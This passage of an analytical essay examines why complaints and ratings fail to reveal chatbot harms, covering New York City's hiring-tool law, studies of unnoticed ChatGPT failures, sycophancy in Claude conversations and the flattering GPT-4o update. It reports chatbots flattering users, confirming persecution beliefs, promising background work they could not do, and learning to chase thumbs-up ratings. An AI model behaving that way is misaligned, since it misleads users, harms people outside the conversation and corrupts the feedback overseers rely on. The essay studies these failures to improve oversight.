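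The pharmacy chain could count its conversations, but the city does not know how many employers use the tools or how many applicants the tools assess. The chance that a violation leads to a complaint is also unknown, so two complaints can't be used to set even a rough upper limit on the number of violations.

### Why a rejected applicant seldom complains

Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job and is rejected. To complain under the law, she first has to know that the employer used a hiring algorithm. The law requires the employer to tell her, but an employer that fails to do so removes her main reason to suspect any violation, including the missing notice.

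A published notice may not help much either. The students were trained and knew that notices and bias audits might exist, but they often failed to find them within half an hour, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Only 31 percent of the documents they took for bias audits were bias audits. Some employers had mixed the right documents in with privacy policies and diversity statements, and one published a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

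An applicant who does learn about the tool still has to work out whether the employer did anything wrong. To spot the kinds of problems the state auditors found, she would need to judge whether an auditor was independent and whether the statistics used suitable data. The department's own staff missed nearly all of those problems.

She then has to find the right office. State auditors found that the online complaint instructions were unclear and gave no explicit guidance on hiring tools. If she called 311 instead, her complaint would probably never reach the department. She also has little to gain by persisting, since a penalty against the employer would not get her the job, and she may want to apply there again.

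### Missing paperwork and discrimination

The comptroller's audit tested whether employers had complied with the law and whether the department would have known if they hadn't, but not whether the tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.5. An employer that has never heard of the law may also be using a fair tool.

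Complaints under the law are therefore mostly about missing bias audits or notices. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites reports of employers that used a tool without meeting these requirements. An applicant who thinks the tool rejected her because of her race would need to complain elsewhere, such as to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Even if everyone with a valid complaint about an audit or notice had reached the department, it would have learned little about discrimination from its complaint log.

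People affected by this kind of discrimination can also rarely detect it. In the example with an impact ratio of 0.8, the tool rejects 60 of 100 women, but at the men's rate it would reject 50. None of the 60 can tell whether she is one of the ten rejected because of the difference.

The published bias audits contain some direct evidence, though employers choose what to publish, and a bad result could help somebody sue them. Of 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. For a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the auditing business. In the interviewees' experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though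 it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

The published ratios can also misrepresent the employers that post them. The department's rules let an employer pool its data with those of other companies that use the same product, so the figures may mainly describe other companies' applicants. Many applicants also do not state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once these people are counted. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Another 40 applicants left the question blank, and five of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's rate would be 50 out of 140, and the ratio would be 0.71. That assumption is extreme, but readers can't rule it out from the published figures.

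In Illinois, by contrast, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). An applicant there can therefore complain about the harm itself, although she too sees only her own rejection.

### The department's reply

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaining, staff training, proper tracking of complaints and more use of the technology office. It said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate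 the potential violations state auditors had found.

The department is right that nobody has shown widespread non-compliance. The 17 problems are unconfirmed and come from an odd sample, and a missing bias audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be exempt. But the department relied on its complaint log and its review of 32 companies, and the state auditors had just shown that both missed things. It could reasonably say only that it did not know how many employers were breaking the law.

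The argument about resources is stronger, because the law is technical and the department received no money to enforce it. That is a good reason not to inspect thousands of employers, but a weaker reason not to ask why complaints are rare, since a small inquiry could be cheap. The state auditors learned a lot just by calling the hotline. They also searched existing federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for likely users of hiring tools, a method that doesn't depend on applicants noticing anything.

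Without such an inquiry, the effect of the promised repairs may be hard to interpret. If complaints rise after the department fixes the routing, it will know that some people had been trying to get through. If complaints stay at one a year, the department will be no better able to tell whether employers are obeying the law or applicants don't know that software assessed them.

### Developments in 2026

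The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The new division could carry out the study of complaints that the department had declined to do. Cunningham and Witt, who also advise employers, warn them not to take little visible enforcement as a sign of low legal risk, because structured reviews can often find violations that individual complaints do not.

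The City Council has also taken up the problem. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a bill from May that would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with an online complaint portal and required public outreach. The bill went to committee. A portal would let people complain without calling the 311 hotline, and outreach might teach some applicants to ask about software, but neither would help an applicant whose employer did not disclose the tool.

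The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could produce evidence that does not come from complaints, but if the researchers take "employees" literally, they will leave out the applicants whom the tools rejected.

Connecticut's new law addresses an earlier stage. It requires no bias audits, but from October 2027 employers must give applicants and employees written notice of a tool's purpose and trade name, and of the kinds and sources of personal data it analyzes. Employers need not give notice where the tool's use would be obvious to a reasonable person. If employers comply, the rejected accountant would at least know which product had assessed her, though not how it had treated everyone else.

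## Chatbot failures that users did not flag

A chatbot user can object to a failure more easily than a rejected job applicant, who may never learn that software assessed her. The chatbot user knows that an AI system wrote the answer, can see it, and can object by typing another message. If people often let failures pass even then, formal complaints probably miss many more.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures that users did not flag in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit material, and drew a random sample of 100,000.

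### How AI models labelled the conversations

Checking one conversation can take a person hours if it involves a long program or an obscure subject, so Potts and Sudhof used AI models as annotators. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 searched each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or an expression of frustration by the user. In the second stage, Opus read a short report of the signals, without the conversation itself, and decided whether the chatbot had failed.

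Opus also judged how the user had responded. A failure was visible if the user noticed and reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or restating the request. It was invisible if the user missed it, or noticed it but moved on without reacting. It was mixed if they caught some problems and missed others.

Opus found failures in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. It labelled 7,632 of them (12 percent) visible, 49,368 (79 percent) invisible and 5,557 (9 percent) mixed.

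Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight overlapping patterns. The three most common each outnumber all the visible failures. Invented examples show how they work:

- **The walkaway.** The conversation ends with the user's goal unmet and no protest. A nurse asks for a cover letter, gets a page of generic phrases about teamwork, and never writes back.
- **The silent mismatch.** The chatbot serves a different goal from the user's, plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it. A tenant asks how to get her deposit back and receives a clear explanation of what deposits are for.
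- **The confidence trap.** The chatbot states something false with complete assurance, and the user accepts it. A cat owner reads that lilies are safe for cats, says thank you, and asks where to plant them.

### Newer models

The chatbots in WildChat ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are long out of date. Potts and Sudhof therefore took 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent only one message, and had four newer models answer the same messages. The original answers had failed 41.7 percent of the time. For the newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), the rate was under 10 percent. (The 63 percent failure rate for the full sample isn't a fair comparison, because it includes longer conversations.)

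Opus labelled most of the remaining failures invisible, but that means little because no user read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The rerun is good evidence that chatbots now fail less often, but it doesn't show whether people notice the remaining failures.

### How far to trust the 79 percent

The original result has a milder version of the same problem. In 63 percent of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and so never reacted to the answer in the chat. Almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. In the longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were invisible, so users reacted to at least part of the problem about half the time.

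The walkaway label is also doubtful, because satisfied and disappointed users both end a conversation by no longer typing. The annotator has to decide from the signals whether the last answer fell short. The nurse may have been happy to have a draft and fixed it herself in two minutes.

It is hard to say how reliable the other labels are. On a test set of 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of the failure labels. Their Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84. But both models were reading the same report of signals. When they labelled failures from the conversations alone, their kappa fell to 0.62. They also agreed much less on the signals themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error and 0.20 for whether it had made an assumption about the request without saying so.

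False alarms would inflate the invisible share, since people seldom object to an answer that was fine. If half of the invisible failures were false alarms, the invisible share would drop from 79 to 65 percent in the full sample, and from 50 to 33 percent in the longer conversations. The main finding would still hold, but it would be weaker.

AI annotators can also overlook real failures. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model write two revisions of each faulty chatbot answer, one with the user's objection and one without it. When only the revision made with the objection fixed the problem, they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. On real conversations, Gemini chose the corrected answer 34 percent of the time for one revising model and 54 percent for another. These figures are rough,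 because human checkers often disagreed with the automated test of whether a real problem had been fixed. Gemini did better on errors the researchers had planted, which are easier to verify, choosing the corrected answer 55 and 81 percent of the time.

In a further test, a model was worse at judging corrections to errors that it could not fix without the user's help. This is a bigger concern for the rerun than for the original sample. Opus is far more capable than the chatbots in WildChat, but in the rerun it graded its own answers and those of similarly capable models, so part of the fall in failures may be due to errors that it missed.

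Finally, not every failure causes harm. The signals of failure include giving the user more than she asked for and answering an unclear request without asking what she meant. A user who gets a birthday poem in the wrong style has to ask again, but she isn't harmed. So we can't use the 63 percent as the harm rate *h* in the earlier calculations.

### Objections and complaints

The 12 percent figure is the rate of objections made in chat, not of formal complaints. Objecting in chat takes a few seconds and may get the user a better answer right away, whereas a complaint form takes longer and usually brings no immediate benefit.

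Objections in chats are quite common. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 17 percent contained negative feedback, 1 percent contained praise, and the other 82 percent expressed no clear opinion. The share depends heavily on what counts as feedback. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, counted rephrased requests as feedback, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. When they gave the same job to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, it found only about 36 percent of the feedback. Opus is much better at this sort of task, but it may still have missed some mild objections and labelled those failures invisible.

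A user who objects in a chat has noticed a problem and attributed it to the AI, but the objection probably won't reach anyone who judges safety unless the company searches its conversations. In the pharmacy example, 2 percent of the customers who blamed the chatbot got a complaint through. If the same share of users who experienced the visible failures had done so, the 12 percent figure would have fallen to about 0.2 percent.

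Peng and colleagues found that users also objected when a chatbot had rightly refused a request, so a company that counts objections needs to check what users are objecting to.

### Why programmers object more

Potts and Sudhof also labelled each conversation by subject and found that, among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They suggest that this is because code is easy to verify and many of the people asking about it are experts inclined to challenge the chatbot. A user whose program crashes learns of the problem within seconds, while someone who asks for a summary of a book she hasn't read gets no such warning. The measure of association can exaggerate small differences, and the contrast between subjects is weaker in the raw counts.

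A small pilot supports this explanation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people AI-written recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Six noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement shown on the page. Only one noticed a factual error, which participants could have found by opening the source material.

The same contrast can occur within a single subject. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines a model's feedback on statistics exams. In one case the model marked "0.30€" wrong because the expected answer was 30 cents, a mistake most students should notice quickly. In others it gave a polished but wrong explanation of a statistical concept, and a student who is still learning the concept has little chance of recognising the error.

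According to Neowin's *New study claims ChatGPT offers wrong programming answers*, Purdue University researchers found in 2024 that programmers failed to catch errors in ChatGPT's answers 39 percent of the time. Code can also run smoothly and still do the wrong thing. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the request could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user discovered this after losing all the data.

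### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

The Excel case comes from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which describes how OpenAI looks for faults that its tests missed. AI judges review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change, and group the problems they find into themes. This method uses objections that would never reach a complaint channel, as well as reactions too slight to count as objections.

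In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and described a different earthquake, then repeated its answer each time the user questioned it. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Human users appeared unable to notice some of the faults. When OpenAI compared judges' ratings with those of human experts, more capable judges were better at finding problems and estimating their severity.

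Conversations in which moods worsen are a sensible place to search first, but if violations are only twice as common there, many will still be in other conversations. Sheahan gives no absolute rates. If, for example, moods worsen in 10 percent of a million conversations, and 2 percent of those contain a violation compared with 1 percent of the rest, then the conversations that the judges examine contain 2,000 violations and the others contain 9,000. Even a perfect judge would find only 18 percent of the total.

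The search would miss the contented cat owner. It would also miss most people who leave after one answer, because they write nothing more that could show a change of mood, as well as harms that users welcome and harms to people outside the conversation. In one case the judges flagged, ChatGPT had polished a user's messages asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. They found it only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A company can avoid this gap by also reviewing randomly chosen conversations.

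### Experiments on noticing errors

Researchers studying real conversations have to infer both the failure and whether the user noticed it, whereas an experimenter who plants an error knows it is there. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a working complaint channel, reported in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had a report button under every answer, instructions to use it, and a small cash bonus for reporting problems. They also had an online textbook and search engines for checking answers.

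On average, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error. The errors lowered practice scores. Participants who encountered them got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made no errors.

That 15 percent is an estimate of the detection probability *p* under conditions that few companies offer. It is fifty times the pharmacy chain's 0.003, and it would presumably fall without the bonus and the instructions. Still, the participants were beginners, and people who know a subject should do better. Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't help someone who knows little or has the wrong idea.

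Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and participants with little chatbot experience reported fewer. A company that relied on the button would hear disproportionately from confident, sceptical users.

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues measured separately whether people noticed an AI's errors and whether they mentioned them. They gave 180 people three decisions each, with the requirements displayed beside the AI's recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement. Participants could accept a recommendation or ask for changes, and the researchers did not warn them to expect errors. In the version where the assistant answered directly, participants named the planted error in 38 percent of cases. When the researchers later explained each error, participants said they had noticed it in 50 percent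 of cases. If those reports are accurate, participants did not mention about a quarter of the errors they noticed, even though the form invited them to request changes. Some may have said they noticed an error only because they had just read about it.

In the other version, the assistant first asked two questions about the participant's preferences. Participants in this version were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time on the assistant's answers and accepted 52 percent of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39 percent in the first version. They named 30 percent of the errors and said they had noticed 40 percent, both less than in the first version, although neither difference was statistically significant. They were less likely to name an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A company that added such questions could therefore see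 satisfaction rise and objections fall while the assistant's error rate stayed the same.

Warning people that AI-written text may contain flaws helps them find the flaws, but not reliably. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, asked 398 people to judge whether AI-written passages were sound, and gave them summaries of the sources. The participants knew they were looking for flaws, nearly all had a degree, and they had just written an essay from the same sources. They caught 779 of 1,592 flawed passages, or 49 percent.

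Many people are sceptical of AI in general, but knowing that a chatbot is sometimes wrong isn't enough for a user to know which answer to check. In a survey described in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70 percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Yet UC Irvine (2025) reported experiments in which people consistently overestimated how reliable a model's answers were.

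Some harms involve no single error that a user could point to. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students debugged machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots, one of which was much more inclined to agree with them. They corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable one, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. 71 percent said they had detected no difference, though this figure is imprecise with so few students. To report the problem, a student would have had to know how much she could have learned from the other chatbot.

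In a follow-up experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic. This is a reason to be concerned that, in Potts and Sudhof's rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave users more than they had asked for in 28 percent of its answers, up from 17 percent for the original chatbots. Li and colleagues also tried a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

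People are much better at catching errors when checking is part of their job and they know what the right answer should be. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The clinician could compare the draft with her memory of the visit. Even so, *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the clinician has to realise that something is missing.

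## Harmful conversations that users rated highly

A user who overlooks a chatbot's mistake won't complain about it, but she has no reason to praise the answer either. Other harmful conversations please the user. Someone who describes a family quarrel to a chatbot may enjoy hearing that she is entirely right, even if believing it estranges her from her sister. If enough users react this way, complaints and ratings will make a harmful version of a chatbot look better than a safe one.

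### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations of this kind on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's chatbot. They used AI models to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values or what she did after the conversation, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead to one of these outcomes, whether or not it did.

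Suppose a woman asks Claude about a quarrel with her sister. The conversation has potential for reality distortion if Claude confirms, without evidence, that the sister is plotting against her. It has potential for value judgment distortion if she lets Claude decide whether her sister is a bad person, and for action distortion if she has Claude write the message that ends the relationship.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where the risk was negligible, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In a comparison with human graders, more than 95 percent of Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a lenient test, because a grader that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

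Severe potential was rare. Anthropic estimates it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

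In some of the severe cases, users said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Claude seldom made up such stories. The most common mechanism was sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them excessively). Users asked for confirmation, received it, and built further beliefs on it.

### How users rated these conversations

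Claude.ai users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate sample of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8 percent had a thumbs-up. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the sample as a whole, so less than about 20 percent of them drew a thumbs-down.

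Part of the difference could come from timing. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 76 percent in October 2024 to 84 percent a year later, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, so they come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. Timing could explain a gap of up to about four percentage points, because no month's overall rate was above 83.7 percent.

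The ratings are also limited because few users give them, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer. But if users had found these conversations unpleasant, the thumbs-up rate should have been below the baseline, and it wasn't.

### Harm that users did not mention

The researchers also searched the 1.5 million conversations for signs that the potential had become actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to say that she regretted sending a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations and signs of actual action distortion in about 2. They found no cases of a user adopting value judgments that were not her own.

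Sharma and colleagues do not treat this last result as evidence that such cases did not occur. Their method can detect them only if the user recognises what has happened and says so in the same conversation. The woman who broke with her sister in December may regret it in March, but by then she has little reason to return to the old chat and tell Claude. She may also never realise that Claude used the word "toxic" before she did.

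By the rule of three, finding no cases of distorted value judgments in 1.5 million conversations would limit their rate to 2 in a million if every affected user had said so in the chat. If only 1 in 100 did, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the corrected limit would be 1 in 5,000. Distorted value judgments could then be about as common as the distorted actions that the researchers found.

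### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company released the update in April 2025, partly because users had liked it in tests. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

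Users' ratings had helped cause the problem. During training, a company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Ratings don't always have this effect on training. Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues had one choose among up to 32 Claude answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so it neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

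Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test that gave a small group of users the new version and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the update. But a model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy.

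Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers from users over the vague unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The harmful version was in general use for four or five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to the company's first account,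 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Why some users did complain

Users were able to report some of the harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how complaints spread on social media. Some users found the new version annoying, while others showed it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. According to the paper, OpenAI noticed because so many people posted about the same problem. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, but does not say how much it contributed to the decision.

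This kind of sycophancy was unusually easy to report. The change was sudden, so users could compare the model with the previous week's version. It affected nearly everyone, and screenshots of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas can be very funny. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that social media draws attention to problems that easily go viral, and that many serious faults don't. If a chatbot became slightly more flattering every month, or flattered only people who believed they were being followed, users might not post about it in large numbers.

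The people who complained were also not necessarily the people at risk. Some had deliberately provoked the model to see what it would say. Users who post screenshots of ChatGPT praising a plan to stop taking medication presumably recognize that the praise is absurd, while users who find it convincing have no reason to complain.

### Experiments on flattery

Experimenters can find out what would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Ratings of real conversations can't provide this comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

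In one of them, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic model, which affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the rest got a non-sycophantic one. On scales from 1 to 7, participants who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

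In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where online commenters had judged the person to be in the wrong, and then read a single reply. The results were similar. In one of these experiments, participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who believed a human had, but sycophancy influenced both groups' judgments about equally.

The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, with no neutral reply in between, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to ordinary politeness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes user studies that included a middle option. Participants discussed topics with an AI that was either objective, an ordinary baseline, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They rated the objective version lowest. Its satisfaction ratings averaged 3.76, versus 4.41 for the baseline, and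 its trust ratings averaged 3.73, versus 4.26. But they did not rate the baseline significantly differently from either sycophantic version.

More flattery therefore doesn't always win more approval. This is only slightly reassuring for a company that relies on ratings, because it could not have used ratings like these to tell whether its chatbot was ordinary or strongly sycophantic, and they would have counted against the objective version.

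Users can recognize flattery when asked about it, though. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated how sycophantic chatbots were, and their ratings for the highly sycophantic ones were 2.3 standard deviations higher than for the less sycophantic ones. But a thumbs-up rating shows only that a user liked the answer, and she may have liked it because it was flattering.

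### When silence counts against safety

In the earlier calculations, harm could only add complaints, so the likelihood ratio of silence was never above 1. Sycophancy breaks this assumption because it also removes complaints. People complain when a chatbot tells them they are wrong, which a sycophantic chatbot seldom does.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives relationship advice, and a reviewer wants to know whether the latest update made it sycophantic. In 10,000 conversations, a balanced version would draw about 3 complaints from users who resent being contradicted, while a sycophantic version would draw 0.5 on average. The sycophantic version would also give harmful advice in 100 conversations. If each of those has a 0.005 chance of producing a complaint, they add another 0.5, for an average total of 1.

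| Expected in 10,000 conversations | Balanced version | Sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about being contradicted | 3 | 0.5 |
| Complaints about harmful advice | 0 | 0.5 |
| All complaints | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of no complaints at all | 5 percent | 37 percent |

A run of 10,000 conversations without a complaint is about 7.4 times as likely if the chatbot is sycophantic as if it is balanced (0.37/0.05). A reviewer who initially put the probability of sycophancy at 50 percent should therefore raise it to 88 percent, and one who started at 10 percent should raise it to 45 percent.

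More generally, let b be the chance that a conversation with the safe version leads to a complaint. If the harmful version removes r of this and adds h·p through the harm itself, then over N conversations

likelihood ratio of silence ≈ exp(−N(b − r + h·p)) / exp(−N·b) = exp(N(r − h·p))

The ratio is above 1 when r is greater than h·p, which means the harmful version prevents more complaints than its harm causes. In the example, the detection probability would have to rise from 0.5 percent to more than 2.5 percent for an absence of complaints to be evidence of safety.

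The company could also count complaints about harmful advice separately from complaints about being contradicted. A lack of complaints about harmful advice is weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. A sudden lack of complaints about being contradicted would be a warning sign.

The same reasoning applies to praise. If users give a thumbs-up to 85 percent of the sycophantic version's answers and 80 percent of the balanced version's, each thumbs-up has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.80, or 1.06. One thumbs-up is very weak evidence, but a steady rate of 85 percent over thousands of ratings would be strong evidence of sycophancy if these were the only two possibilities.

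Few complaints and high ratings usually aren't evidence of sycophancy, because users also complain less and praise more when a chatbot gets better. If a sycophantic chatbot and an honest but tactful one would each draw 1 complaint in 10,000 conversations, the complaint rate can't distinguish them. Claude's rising approval is ambiguous for this reason. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next, so the rise may be mostly due to better answers, but the ratings can't confirm this.

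The ratio can also differ between channels. Users approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test, so a high thumbs-up rate was, if anything, a reason for concern. On social media, the same version drew far more complaints than its predecessor, so a week with few complaints there would have been evidence of safety. The evidence that people approve of sycophantic AI comes mainly from ratings, and none of it comes from counts of formal complaints. A company should therefore find out whether harmful behavior raises or lowers the number of complaints in its own channel before it treats their absence as evidence for or against safety.

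### Whether users' approval settles the matter

A critic could object that adults can decide for themselves what helps them. If a woman asks Claude to write a difficult message, likes the result and presses thumbs-up, a researcher who calls the conversation harmful is replacing her judgment with his own. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this. They say the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice, for example, may not be harmed by doing so.

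But the researchers define disempowerment by the user's own values, and sometimes users themselves say that a conversation went wrong. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They might well have given Claude a thumbs-up before sending the messages. In the rated sample, thumbs-up rates were well below the baseline for conversations with signs that the user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. This is partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

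Most users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and the thumbs-up rate for these conversations stayed above the baseline, so the critic can't be answered by pointing to regret. But this dispute is about facts, and whether the police are following someone doesn't depend on how satisfied she is with the chatbot that told her so. Some of these users appeared to have lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble as a result.

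The critic has a stronger case about conversations that have only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues' test of the preference model included an answer that told a parent to hold firm during a toddler's tantrum and supplied the words to say. They classed this answer as disempowering. The answer they classed as not disempowering gave almost the same advice but added that the parent knew the child best. Many parents would reasonably prefer the first answer, so the share of conversations with disempowerment potential does not measure how often users are harmed.

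The objection also leaves out people outside the conversation. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues became less willing to apologise to someone else. A user can forgive a chatbot for misleading her, but her thumbs-up doesn't measure harm to the person still waiting for an apology.

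## Claude Code in 2026: faults that users reported before tests found them

Users can complain less when a model flatters them, but they tend to complain when a fault gets in their way. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which a Claude model reads, writes and runs code for them. In March and April 2026, its users complained for weeks, correctly, that it had got worse.

Anthropic began investigating users' reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, traces the problems to three changes.

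| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Worse code |

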